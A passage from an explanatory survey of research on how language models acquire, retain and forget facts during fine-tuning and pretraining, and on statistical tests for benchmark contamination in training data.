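| School maths problems | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| The same problems with a harmless opening phrase | 74.1 | 72.4 |
| Average of other maths and science tests | 60.2 | 58.1 |

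The later checkpoint looks slightly better on the ordinary test and worse on the other two. Ruan and colleagues also report that its answers were less varied and its confidence was a worse guide to whether it was right. They saw perplexity rise with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but earlier with full fine-tuning.

These are small differences between two checkpoints, and the training data was reasoning, not arbitrary facts. Some of the rise in perplexity may also be harmless. The researchers measured it on a single written solution to each problem, so a model that gives more probability to another valid solution has a higher perplexity. One of their other examples, a set of hard science questions, is also weak. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 40.5 while accuracy ended at 25%, the same as guessing among four options.

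The same applies to facts. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the probability a model assigns to "Italy" as Milan's country from 95% to 51%. If the model always outputs its most probable answer, it still outputs "Italy" and its score doesn't change, but the loss on that answer has risen from 0.05 to 0.67. A reworded question or a little more training could then change the answer.

A small test can miss even outright losses. If Llama 3 had lost as much as Kaplan and colleagues' smallest model, a tester would need to ask it 18 questions that it used to get right to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Li and colleagues asked four. Questions about whether mammals are vertebrates should also be among the last that a model starts getting wrong.

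The choice of baseline can also make a drop in accuracy look smaller. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned their smallest model on 15,000 examples of ordinary instructions. An AI judge came to prefer the model's responses to reference answers about half the time, up from about 39%, but the model's accuracy on known facts fell from a peak of 86.9% to 79.5%. The final score was 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 below the original model's, because the first few epochs had improved the model's accuracy.

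### Invented things that pass for real

Training on false documents can also weaken a model's sense of what exists, which ordinary benchmarks don't test. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, made 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained for one epoch on 10,000 documents written as if a single false fact were true. They then gave each model prompts such as "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Orrenite is an invented mineral, one of 24 invented things that they paired with real things of the same type. The figures are average probabilities of "real":

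| Model | Real things | Invented things | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false fact (average of 25) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained with each fact stated in the prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The models became much more likely to accept things that don't exist, but they did not start to doubt real things, and their scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within noise of the original model's. The difference fell less for famous fictional names such as Hogwarts, from 0.992 to 0.925.

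The model in the last row was trained on documents about 1,025 false facts, plus some documents about true ones. Each document followed a prompt that stated its fact. The model's smaller loss may come from that format, but its training also included ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers, which could have kept it close to the original, much as the frozen copy did for Kaplan and colleagues.

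Sutradhar and Roger use the difference in scores between real and invented things to cancel out any general preference for the word "real". This can't remove the preference fully, because real things already scored near 1 and had little room to rise. Part of the effect may therefore be a general preference for "real" instead of a lost ability to tell real things from invented ones. Overlap between names doesn't obviously explain the effect, since one false fact need have nothing to do with minerals or rivers. A habit of accepting whatever a text presents as true seems to explain it better.

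### Reconciling "no cost" with "clear cost"

The most likely reason Li and colleagues saw no damage is that they taught few facts, at most 817 answers to questions on many different subjects. In the experiment with invented places, learning 1,000 plausible names lowered the score by several points, while learning a million lowered it by 39. A loss of a few points would not show up in six sample answers. But teaching few facts can still do damage, as it did in the models trained on one false fact and 10,000 documents.

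Their use of LoRA explains less. When Kaplan and colleagues repeated their main experiment with LoRA on all the layers, accuracy on known facts ended at 81.4% with rank 16 and 83.4% with rank 64, against 78.0% for full fine-tuning. Lamini's rank of 32 lies between the two, so it might have avoided a quarter to a third of the loss in accuracy. The smaller adapter did not preserve known facts better than the larger one. Pletenev and colleagues also saw benchmark scores fall after they used LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 8B new facts.

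Gekhman and colleagues found that the harm grew as the model fitted facts it didn't already know. Li and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, until the loss was near zero, which makes the claim that the training does no harm harder to believe. Early stopping works mainly by leaving the new facts unlearned, so it doesn't help someone who wants the model to store them.

Teaching facts in a better way could cause smaller losses than those published. Gekhman and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues both used a single question per fact, and O'Neill and colleagues found that models kept far more of their earlier facts when they learned later ones from varied examples. The most direct evidence that the loss can be small comes from Kaplan and colleagues, whose penalty kept it to about 2 points for 8,000 new facts. They measured that loss on questions with known answers, so we don't yet know whether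 the same penalty would stop a model from treating orrenite as real.

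## Made-up facts inserted into ordinary pretraining

Most of the experiments described so far either fine-tuned a finished model or trained a small one on little besides invented facts. In ordinary pretraining, a fact turns up now and then among billions of words about other things, and the model has to retain it until it comes up again. Researchers study this by inserting invented texts into a normal training corpus. They have found that a model learns a little from each exposure and forgets some of it before the next, and that it can often complete an inserted text when it can't yet recall the fact from a person's name alone.

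### Drawing lots for each text

The design works like a randomised drug trial. Researchers prepare many texts of the same kind, such as biographies, and choose at random how many copies of each to insert into the training data and where. Some texts get no copies and serve as controls. Because the texts are assigned at random, those inserted 16 times, for example, are on average no simpler or more predictable than the controls. If the model does better on them, the copies caused the improvement.

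A second model, trained on the same corpus without insertions, makes another comparison possible. Let $P_k$ be the average score of the model with insertions on texts with $k$ copies, and $S$ the average score of the model without them. Then

$$P_k - S = (P_k - P_0) + (P_0 - S).$$

The first bracket is the effect of a text's own copies. The second is the effect of the other inserted texts, which may teach the model the format or the typical answers. Suppose the model trained without insertions gets 10% of questions right, and the model trained with them gets 15% on the controls and 60% on texts with 16 copies. Of the 50-point gain on those texts, 45 points come from the copies and 5 from the other inserted texts.

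### Small gains that fade

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used a simpler version of this design. They took unfinished checkpoints of OLMo, a fully open language model, and resumed pretraining on its usual data with invented passages mixed in, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. The passages appeared once, ten times in identical words, or ten times in different words. Repeated passages appeared every 100 training steps. The baseline was the model's score just before the first exposure, which is reasonable because the facts were invented.

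Each of the 120 passages came with 15 test sentences, and the researchers measured the log-probability the model gave to a short phrase in each sentence. Five sentences came word for word from the passage, five were rewordings, and five required combining several of its statements. Scores for all three types jumped each time the model trained on the passage, then fell until the next time. The jump was largest for the exact wording and smallest for combinations. When the passage was worded differently each time, the gap between exact and reworded sentences almost disappeared.

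To describe the forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated the share $R$ of the total gain that the model still had $t$ steps after its peak. It followed

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1},$$

so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. A larger $a$ means faster forgetting. These are the values for the 7-billion-weight model at three stages of pretraining:

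| Test sentence and exposure | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion | 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording, identical copies | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Exact wording, reworded copies | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Rewording, identical copies | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Rewording, reworded copies | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Combination, identical copies | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Combination, reworded copies | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

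Chang and colleagues conclude that the model forgets more slowly when the wording varies. This holds at the first two stages but not clearly at the last. Identical copies gave bigger gains at first on all three tests, but by the end of the run the model scored about the same under both schedules. Variety mattered far more in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, probably because their questions contained only a name, whereas Chang and colleagues' test sentences supply a good deal of context.

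The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure to a made-up fact than the 1-billion-parameter model. But a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on 170 billion, so further pretraining did not make the model learn new facts faster. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 128 increased the gain per exposure but also made the model forget faster.

Chang and colleagues propose a "learnability threshold" based on this result. If a fact comes up so rarely that the model loses each gain before the next exposure, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. This would explain why models know so little about obscure subjects. The threshold is still a hypothesis because they tested only one interval between exposures and extrapolated the time to complete forgetting from the fitted line.

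### From no copies to 256

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the full randomised design on a larger scale. They trained eight main models from scratch, one for each combination of size (1 or 8 billion weights), corpus (100 or 500 billion tokens) and content (with or without insertions). The models with and without insertions otherwise trained in the same way on the same web text.

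The insertions included book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions. Most kinds of text got 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, and smaller sets got only 0, 1, 16 or 256. There were about 28 controls for each text with 256 copies. The researchers first removed 7,540 web documents that matched an inserted text, because extra copies would have made the counts wrong. They then inserted each copy whole between two ordinary documents. The insertions totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and did not lower the models' scores on general benchmarks.

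One simple test compares the model's loss on an inserted text with its loss on a control. The table gives the probability that a biography inserted a given number of times has a lower loss than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance level. All three models were trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | 8B, no insertions | 1B, with insertions | 8B, with insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.506 | 0.538 |
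| 4 | 0.499 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.519 | 0.696 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.486 | 0.928 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 0.516 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first column is a check on the lottery. The model in that column never saw any of the biographies, so it should score about 0.5 throughout, and it does. By this measure, a single copy of a biography had almost no effect, even on the larger model.

On nearly every test, the 8-billion-weight model's memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on the smaller corpus. Chang and colleagues' forgetting curves suggest that this was because the model had longer to forget a text between copies. A text with 16 copies came up about once every 3,000 steps in the smaller corpus and once every 15,000 in the larger. Wei and colleagues call the weaker effect of copies in a larger corpus "dilution" and recommend it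 as a way to protect private data.

The timing of the insertions also strongly affected memorisation. In six further runs, each training a model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, the insertions were limited to one quarter or one half of training. The finished model had not memorised them when they all came in the first quarter, but when they all came in the last quarter, it had memorised more than when they were spread evenly. Checkpoints showed memorisation rising during the insertions, peaking when they stopped and then declining. A finished model can therefore memorise one fact much better than another that was mentioned equally often.

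### What the model can do with a biography

The inserted biographies follow a template with fixed sentences in a fixed order, like the basic set in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, and the results were similar. The 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus identified a missing detail almost perfectly after only 16 copies when given the rest of the biography, but did much worse when given only the name. When given only the name and nationality, it mostly did worse on details the later they came in the biography.

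Some of the details can be guessed, because Wei and colleagues chose names, birthplaces and universities to suit each person's nationality. Like the name-guesser in the toy example, even the models trained without insertions could often infer a nationality from a name, so their results show how much can be guessed. The models trained with insertions also assigned higher probability to the control biographies than the models without them did, which must come from training on the template and its typical contents.

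Each biography also included a long random identifier. The model could pick the right identifier from a list and could write it out after the full biography, but when given only the name, it continued with a generic statement instead of the identifier. Wei and colleagues therefore treat all their scores as lower bounds on what the model has stored.

They also trained models on biographies that were reworded in each copy. When given the rest of the biography, the 8-billion-weight model chose the right detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. When given only the name, it did better than the model trained on exact copies, provided the number of copies was high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues similarly report that the conditions for memorising wording may differ from those for memorising facts. The benefit of rewording also depended on model size, and the 1-billion-weight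 model could not write out the details at all after training on rewordings.

### Recognising an answer before recalling it

Picking an identifier from a list is easier than writing it out, and Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models learn to do the two at different times. Instead of inserting facts into pretraining, they fine-tuned eight open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion weights on ten wordings of each of 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. They then asked the models either what the cure was or whether a named substance was the cure, and some of the named substances were wrong.

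Every model learned to recognise correct answers before it could recall them. For a while, a model could judge whether answers were correct at well above chance, but could produce almost none of them. The smallest Phi-4 model's recall never caught up with its recognition, and it was impossible to tell from the training loss when the gap between the two opened or closed. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall dropped sharply while recognition declined more gradually.

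Recognising a fact takes less information than recalling it, so a model can be better at recognition without having two separate memories. Suppose a model has narrowed an answer down from 100 equally likely options to ten. It can accept the right answer and reject 90 of the 99 wrong ones, which gives an average accuracy of about 95%, but if it has to name the answer, it will be right only 10% of the time.

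Davidson and colleagues updated facts by replacing the old answer with a new one in every training sentence. The models then gave the new answer when asked for it, but when asked whether each answer was correct, they often confirmed both. The training text included no statement that the old answer was now wrong.

### Whether inserted test questions help with new ones

When Wei and colleagues inserted test questions into pretraining data, the models' gains were mostly limited to those questions. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of each question was enough to raise accuracy on the inserted questions from three of the tests: PopQA (facts about people, places and works), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and PIQA (everyday physics). Accuracy on the control questions mostly matched that of models without insertions, apart from small gains on PopQA and some versions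 of HellaSwag.

WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out which of two things a word in a sentence refers to. Its questions come in pairs that differ by a word or so and have opposite answers, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large" and the same sentence with "small". Wei and colleagues inserted only one question from each pair into the training data. The models then did worse on the other question than on questions they had never seen in any form, presumably because they repeated the answer that went with the familiar wording.

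The models also failed to carry over what they learned between formats. When the researchers inserted some WinoGrande questions into the corpus as multiple-choice questions but tested them as sentences with a gap, more copies made the models less accurate. On MMLU, models trained on reworded questions scored at chance on the originals. This may reflect trouble with the format more than failure to learn the facts, since the 8-billion-weight model scored only 28% on MMLU overall after 100 billion tokens, and guessing gives 25%.

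Randomised controls work only if the units being randomised are really separate. In ELLie, a test of sentences with omitted words, many questions share the same first sentence, but the random assignment treated them as separate texts. Some control questions therefore had closely related questions with many copies in the training data. Models with insertions got over half of the control questions right, while models without insertions scored near zero. This gap looked like generalisation, but Wei and colleagues noticed the shared sentences and dropped the test from their analysis of dilution.

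### Ten experiments in one run

Training a model from scratch for every question takes a lot of compute, so Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, combined ten experiments in a single run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.5 billion weights, on 210 billion tokens, 1.8% of which they modified. They kept the starting weights and the order of the remaining data the same as in the original run, which they used for comparison.

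In one experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk set a target for how much the model should learn and used an algorithm to adjust the number of exposures, rather than following the usual method of fixing the exposures and measuring what the model learned. They took four of Chang and colleagues' invented passages, had another model write 10,000 rewordings of each, and prepared four questions per passage. The target was for the average probability of the right answers to rise steadily from 0 to 0.08. The algorithm checked this average every 1,000 steps. If it was more than 5% below target, the algorithm doubled the number of passages in the next stretch of training, and if it was more than 5% above, it halved the number. Later in training, the algorithm made smaller changes.

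The probability ended at 0.05, and the model answered 25% of questions about the passages correctly. Bordt and Pawelczyk call this successful acquisition, which seems to overstate the result. The algorithm had inserted 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million per passage. Even at 2,000 tokens per version, the model had trained on more than 3,000 versions of each passage. The number of exposures a fact needs depends heavily on the test. In Hubble, 16 copies were enough for near-perfect answers, but the model was much larger and chose each answer from a list, with the rest of the biography in its prompt.

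The 6.5 million tokens are also a poor estimate of the minimum, partly because there were only four passages. The algorithm inserted more text whenever the model fell behind, so the amount depended on the model's progress instead of on chance, and the probability fluctuated a lot from one check to the next.

Another of the ten experiments removed text instead of adding it. Bordt and Pawelczyk found 1,000 sequences that the original model could complete word for word, many of them from software licences and other boilerplate, and removed every exact copy from the corpus. The retrained model still completed 74.4% of them. Near-copies presumably remained in the data. As in Morris and colleagues' work, a verbatim completion doesn't prove that the model trained on that exact text.

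### Checking for interference

Combining several experiments in one training run is useful only if they don't affect each other. Wei and colleagues checked this by training three extra models, each with only one group of insertions (copyright, privacy or test questions). The results matched those of the model with all three. This check is convincing but requires a new training run for each group.

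Bordt and Pawelczyk designed a cheaper check that researchers can do before the main run. They take an existing checkpoint and train it for 100 steps with the data from just one experiment, at a high dose of about 1% of the training text. Then they measure the outcomes of all the experiments. If $Y_i^{\{j\}}$ is the outcome of experiment $i$ after training on the data of experiment $j$, and $Y_i^{\emptyset}$ is the outcome without any of the data, the interference is

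$$Y_i^{\{j\}} - Y_i^{\emptyset} \quad \text{for } i \neq j.$$

Repeating this for every experiment fills a square table whose off-diagonal entries should be close to zero. A final row gives the outcomes after training on all the data together, to catch effects that appear only in combination.

They applied the check to ten standard benchmarks to show that it can detect interference. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant effects among their own experiments. The check could not cover the removal experiment, because the checkpoint had already been trained on those sequences. A test of 100 steps could also miss interactions that build up slowly. But the full run gives some reassurance, since the model's accuracy on 10,000 held-out benchmark questions was 55.15%, compared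 with 55.51% for the original.

### Counting real facts instead

Researchers can also leave the corpus unchanged and count how often real facts appear in it. Counting them is difficult because a text may call the Buffalo Bills "Buffalo" or "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled such references throughout English Wikipedia and trained 12 models of up to a billion weights on it. For any fact, researchers can look up which training steps contained a passage that mentions both the subject and the answer.

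The number of these shared passages predicted a model's accuracy better than the number of mentions of either one alone or the popularity of their Wikipedia pages. The largest models improved on facts with at least 100 shared passages but hardly at all on rarer ones.

Gottesman and colleagues then tested a billion-weight model every 20,000 steps. As expected, it learned more of the frequent facts, but it also forgot more of them. Between checks, it lost 5.2% of the facts with over 1,000 shared passages and picked up 8% of those with ten or fewer. It may have forgotten more of the frequent facts partly because it had learned more of them and so had more to forget. The model was also right about very frequent facts more often when the passages named both the subject and the answer instead of using phrases like "the 47th president".

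None of these patterns establishes a cause. Facts that appear often also tend to appear in more wordings and alongside more related facts, and any of these could be what helps the model. Passages that give full names may also be clearer in other ways. Wei and colleagues note that it is similarly hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was repeated or because it was simple. More accurate counts don't solve the problem, because the facts still differ in these other ways.

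Davidson and colleagues' tests of commercial models have this weakness too. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about share index closing values, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For older and less widely covered events, the models could often recognise the right answer but not recall it, which fits the idea that recall takes more exposure than recognition. But nobody outside the companies knows how often those numbers appeared in training. The topics also differ in predictability. A closing value is usually near the previous day's, so a model can narrow it down, while lottery numbers are random.

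Random insertion removes these differences between the groups. If chance decides which biographies get 4 copies and which get 64, those with more copies won't be systematically clearer, simpler or better connected to the rest of the corpus. Gottesman and colleagues call for a similar experiment on names, in which researchers would replace indirect references with explicit ones and see whether the model learns more.

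An invented person appears only in the texts the researchers inserted, while a real person also appears in news stories, lists and other people's biographies. The number of copies a model needs of an invented fact may therefore be a poor guide to the number it needs of a real one.

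## What cannot be reproduced without the developers' data

Outsiders can repeat most of the fine-tuning experiments on facts, because they need only a downloadable model and a list of questions and answers. But they can't establish what a model such as Llama 3 was trained on before the experiment began. This matters whenever the facts are real, because the result then depends on how often those facts appeared in pretraining, in what wording and how late.

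### What outsiders can rerun

| Question | What a rerun needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model store random answers? | Model weights and an invented fact set | Anyone |
| Does shuffling sentences help a small model trained from scratch? | A program that writes biographies, and modest computing power | Anyone |
| How often had the model read a real fact? | The pretraining corpus | The developer, or anyone if the model is fully open |
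| When did the model learn or forget it? | The order of the corpus and intermediate checkpoints | The developer, or anyone if the model is fully open |
| Is a company's accuracy figure right? | The customer's questions and documents | The company and its customer |

The Lamini experiment on ordinary Llama 3 belongs in the top row, although anyone repeating it would have to guess the missing details. Lamini's accuracy figure for questions about a database belongs in the bottom row.

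A rerun on public data may not match the original. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, tested PMC-LLaMA-13B, a medical model whose developers had fine-tuned it on public exam questions. Given 50 tokens of a training text, the published model reproduced a run of at least 30 further tokens 18.2% of the time. When the researchers themselves fine-tuned PMC-LLaMA-13B on the same exam questions, the rate was 3.0%. On a second set of exam questions, the rates were 18.9% and 0.01%. The difference presumably came from something in the original training, perhaps the number of epochs or extra data.

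The same team also fine-tuned models on 10,000 patient records from a Yale hospital system. The records are rightly private, so outsiders can't check the results, although they can inspect the code.

### How an unknown corpus spoils a comparison

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on true answers and on random ones, as Lamini did, and compares the loss curves. If the model already gives a true answer a probability of one half after pretraining, fine-tuning has to add only one bit to make that answer certain, compared with about 165 bits for a random 32-character string. The run with true answers would then mostly test whether the model can retrieve what it already stored, while the run with random answers would test whether it can store something new.

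If the model learns the true answers faster, the researcher can't tell whether true statements are easier to learn or whether the model had read them before. Similar learning curves are also hard to interpret, because one run may have stored far more than the other. With a fully open model, the researcher could search the training corpus for each answer and set aside any that appear there.

Li, Qian and colleagues faced this problem with Meditron-7B, a version of Llama 2 7B trained further on medical text. Meditron reproduced 30-token runs from clinical guidelines 10.48% of the time, compared with 1.23% for Llama 2. On abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers, the rates were almost the same (0.50% for Meditron and 0.51% for Llama 2), even though Meditron had trained on the abstracts. The researchers suggest that Llama 2's own pretraining data may have included them. But the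 extra training also made little difference on full-text papers (0.25% and 0.18%), so Meditron may instead have seen each paper too few times to memorise it. Deciding between these explanations would require Llama 2's pretraining data.

### Checking that a fact is new to the model

The simplest way to check whether a model already knows a fact is to ask it before training. Dai and colleagues did this with a sample of their obscure real facts, and the models knew few of those sampled. For the patching tests, they also removed every one-fact or two-fact question that the original model could answer.

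However, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is new to the model. Allen-Zhu and Li's model failed most questions about biographies it had stored, and in Wu and colleagues' experiment, training on some memorised pairs made others available. Fine-tuning on facts that a model seems not to know may therefore partly unlock facts it had already stored. A more sensitive check would compare the probability of the right answer with those of wrong answers of the same type, averaged over many facts. But a model can also favour the right answer because of a hint in the name, as when "Linh Dao" suggests Hanoi.

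Using invented people avoids this problem only until someone publishes text about them. Uriah Hawthorne and his *Abyssal Melodies* have been online since 2023, so the training data of a model trained in 2026 may well include them. Generating new names for each experiment solves this, but an invented person still isn't equivalent to a real one, and the style of the names can change the result, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues.

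Another option is to use facts that are newer than the model's training data. For Hubble, a set of models trained with randomly inserted texts, Wei and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia articles about events after the corpus's cutoff date, and chose two test sets created after that date. They still searched the corpus for matches, which required access to it.

For many commercial models, the training cutoff date is uncertain. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncovering the Tells* that the developers of Kimi-k2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have not specified one. A recent article can also contain old facts, such as the birthplace of a newly appointed minister. Recent text also differs from older text in topic and style, so a model may do worse on it for reasons unrelated to its training data.

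### Testing whether a benchmark's order is familiar

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a contamination test that needs no access to the training corpus and limits the false positive rate. The test uses the fact that the questions in many benchmarks could have been published in any order. The published order should be no more probable than a random one under a model that never trained on the benchmark file, but it may be more probable if the model trained on the file and memorised the order.

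The basic version measures the model's probability for the whole file in its published order and in $m$ random orders. If $b$ of the random orders are more probable than the published one, then

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{m + 1}.$$

The four sentences about Ingrid, Tiago, Linh and Mateo can be arranged in 24 orders. If they are published as a file in random order, and the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of the other 23, then $p = 1/24 \approx 0.042$, which is how often a model not trained on the file would do so by chance.

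With 100 random orders, $p$ can never fall below $1/101$, which is too weak for an auditor who wants to test many models and benchmarks. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into $r$ consecutive blocks and shuffle each block separately. For block $i$, they calculate

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled order}),$$

and then test whether the average $\bar s$ is above zero, using

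$$t = \frac{\bar s}{\hat\sigma / \sqrt r},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the $s_i$. Suppose five blocks give differences of 2.1, 0.4, 1.5, −0.3 and 1.3. The average is 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.95 and $t$ is 2.36, so $p$ is about 0.04. The published order does not have to beat every shuffled one, and it can even do worse than average in one block, as long as it does better overall.

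To see what the test can detect, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on about 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They inserted ten test sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 questions, which they had shuffled first to make sure that the order was random:

| Copies in the training data | Test sets | $p$ with blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA | 0.16, 0.48, 0.46 |
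| 10 | MNLI, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions | $2\times10^{-11}$, $3\times10^{-13}$, zero to machine precision |
| 50 or 100 | PIQA and three parts of MMLU | zero to machine precision |

In a further experiment with one to seven copies, the test became reliable at about four copies and detected nothing with only one.

Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and found little evidence of contamination. Outside MMLU, which needed special treatment because parts of it are not in random order, the only low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions. With 28 such tests, there is about a 3% chance of at least one p-value that low by luck, and Oren and colleagues call the result borderline.

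The test detects whether a model has memorised a benchmark file, not whether it has memorised the facts in it. A model could have read every answer in TruthfulQA on the web and still assign no higher probability to the questions in their original order than in a shuffled one. The test would also miss training on the benchmark if the developer had shuffled the questions, reworded them or stored each one as a separate document. For an experiment like Lamini's, it could confirm that the model had seen the benchmark but could not rule this out.

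### Later uses of the order test

The published order also has to be random, and results are hard to interpret when it isn't. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, applied the test to several open models with about 7 billion weights and flagged all of them except the Gemma base model. The flagged models included versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, for which Oren and colleagues had found almost nothing on other benchmarks. One of the benchmarks in *MEGAVERSE*, XQuAD, groups questions about the same passage, which could make its published order more probable even to a model that had never seen it. The Gemma result is weak evidence against this explanation, since the grouping should have affected that model too.

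Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, checked for such false alarms. They tested models that answer questions about medical images, and added BLIP-2, an older model that is unlikely to have trained on the benchmarks. Two of the 12 main combinations of model and benchmark had $p$ below 0.01:

| Model and benchmark | Published order | Arbitrary new order | BLIP-2, published order |
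|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, SLAKE | 0.0005 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, PathVQA | 0.002 | 0.28 to 0.44 | 0.0016 |

BLIP-2 also assigned a higher likelihood to PathVQA's published order, so the researchers attribute this result to the benchmark, which groups its questions by microscope slide. The SLAKE result held up under the same check. The study's clearest sign of contamination came from a public copy of a third benchmark, OmniMedVQA, where the test flagged all five of the medical and general models but not BLIP-2.

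The test can't show that data is clean, though other researchers have used it for that purpose. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) combined it with two other methods to choose uncontaminated model-benchmark pairs from 14 models and four benchmarks, and counted $p$ below 0.05 as a sign of contamination. By that rule, the three test sets that Oren and colleagues had inserted once would count as clean. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) ran the test on eight small models with 520 harmful instructions and found nothing significant. That result is stronger evidence against heavy repetition of the file than against a few copies.

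### When "no evidence" means too little power

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how much contamination an audit could miss. They consider detectors that give each question a score and compare the average with that of questions known to be unseen. Let $m$ be the number of questions and $e$ the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detection with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the share of questions the model has seen must be at least about

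$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt m}.$$

For TruthfulQA's 817 questions and a gap of half a standard deviation, the formula gives 17%, or about 140 questions, so a leak of 50 would usually go unnoticed. The formula is only a rough guide, because in Shihab and colleagues' own trials it gave unreliable sample sizes when there were few questions.

Fully open models let researchers check detectors against known training data. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three detectors other than the order test on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. One detector compares a suspect dataset with a similar one that the model has not seen. For all three sizes of OLMo 2, it wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the training questions of MMLU and DROP, a reading test. The researchers think it was detecting differences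 between the two sets of questions. They conclude that such tests can't replace a record of what went into the training data. An earlier review, *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), examined 50 papers on detection and showed that some of the methods' assumptions fail in practice.

When seen and unseen texts differ only by chance, one or two copies of a text in the training data leave almost no detectable signal. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a detector that reads a model's internal state and scored 54.0 for one copy and 51.9 for two, where 50 is chance. The paper recommends that benchmark makers withhold a random part of the questions when they publish the rest. Auditors could later compare a model's behaviour on the two parts, which differ only in that one was public. This uses the same logic as inserting biographies at random, but it works on models whose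 corpus nobody outside the company can see. ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have no randomly withheld part.

### What commercial interfaces still allow

The order test needs the model's probability for every token of a text that the tester supplies. Anyone with enough hardware can get this from an open-weight model, but the main commercial interfaces offer much less:

- Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a page of its documentation stored in October 2026, lists requests for token probabilities as "Ignored" in the interface that imitates OpenAI's.
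- OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message saying that such models don't support token probabilities.
- According to *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 post on the same forum, those two models do return probabilities when the user switches reasoning off. But these are for the text the model writes, and the order test needs them for the benchmark.
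- A user who requested probabilities from Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash reports a refusal in *Get logprobs at output token level*.

Lau and colleagues tried to detect training data without using the model's probabilities. Their method gives a model the start of a document and records whether the next token it produces is correct, then repeats the test with other documents from the same dataset placed in front. The added documents usually help with an unfamiliar document but can disrupt recall of a memorised one. On 11 open models with known training data, a dataset the model had seen scored higher than an unseen one about 95% of the time. Part of this may come from differences in date and topic, because the unseen datasets were newer.

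The method did not work well on commercial services. It relies on "prefill", in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues it. With Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, 93% of the replies sounded like an assistant talking rather than a continuation of the text, and the right token appeared about 1% of the time. The results for Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models did not clearly separate older datasets from ones published in 2026. Some providers have since withdrawn prefill from their newer models.

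### What developers disclose

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that most developers of open-weight models publish little about their training data beyond the number of tokens. For their own model, from a group of Swiss institutions, they released the scripts that rebuild the training data, along with the training code and intermediate checkpoints. They used only openly available sources and removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even from older copies of the web. OLMo 2's developers are similarly open, so Zarzecki and colleagues knew that its later training included the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

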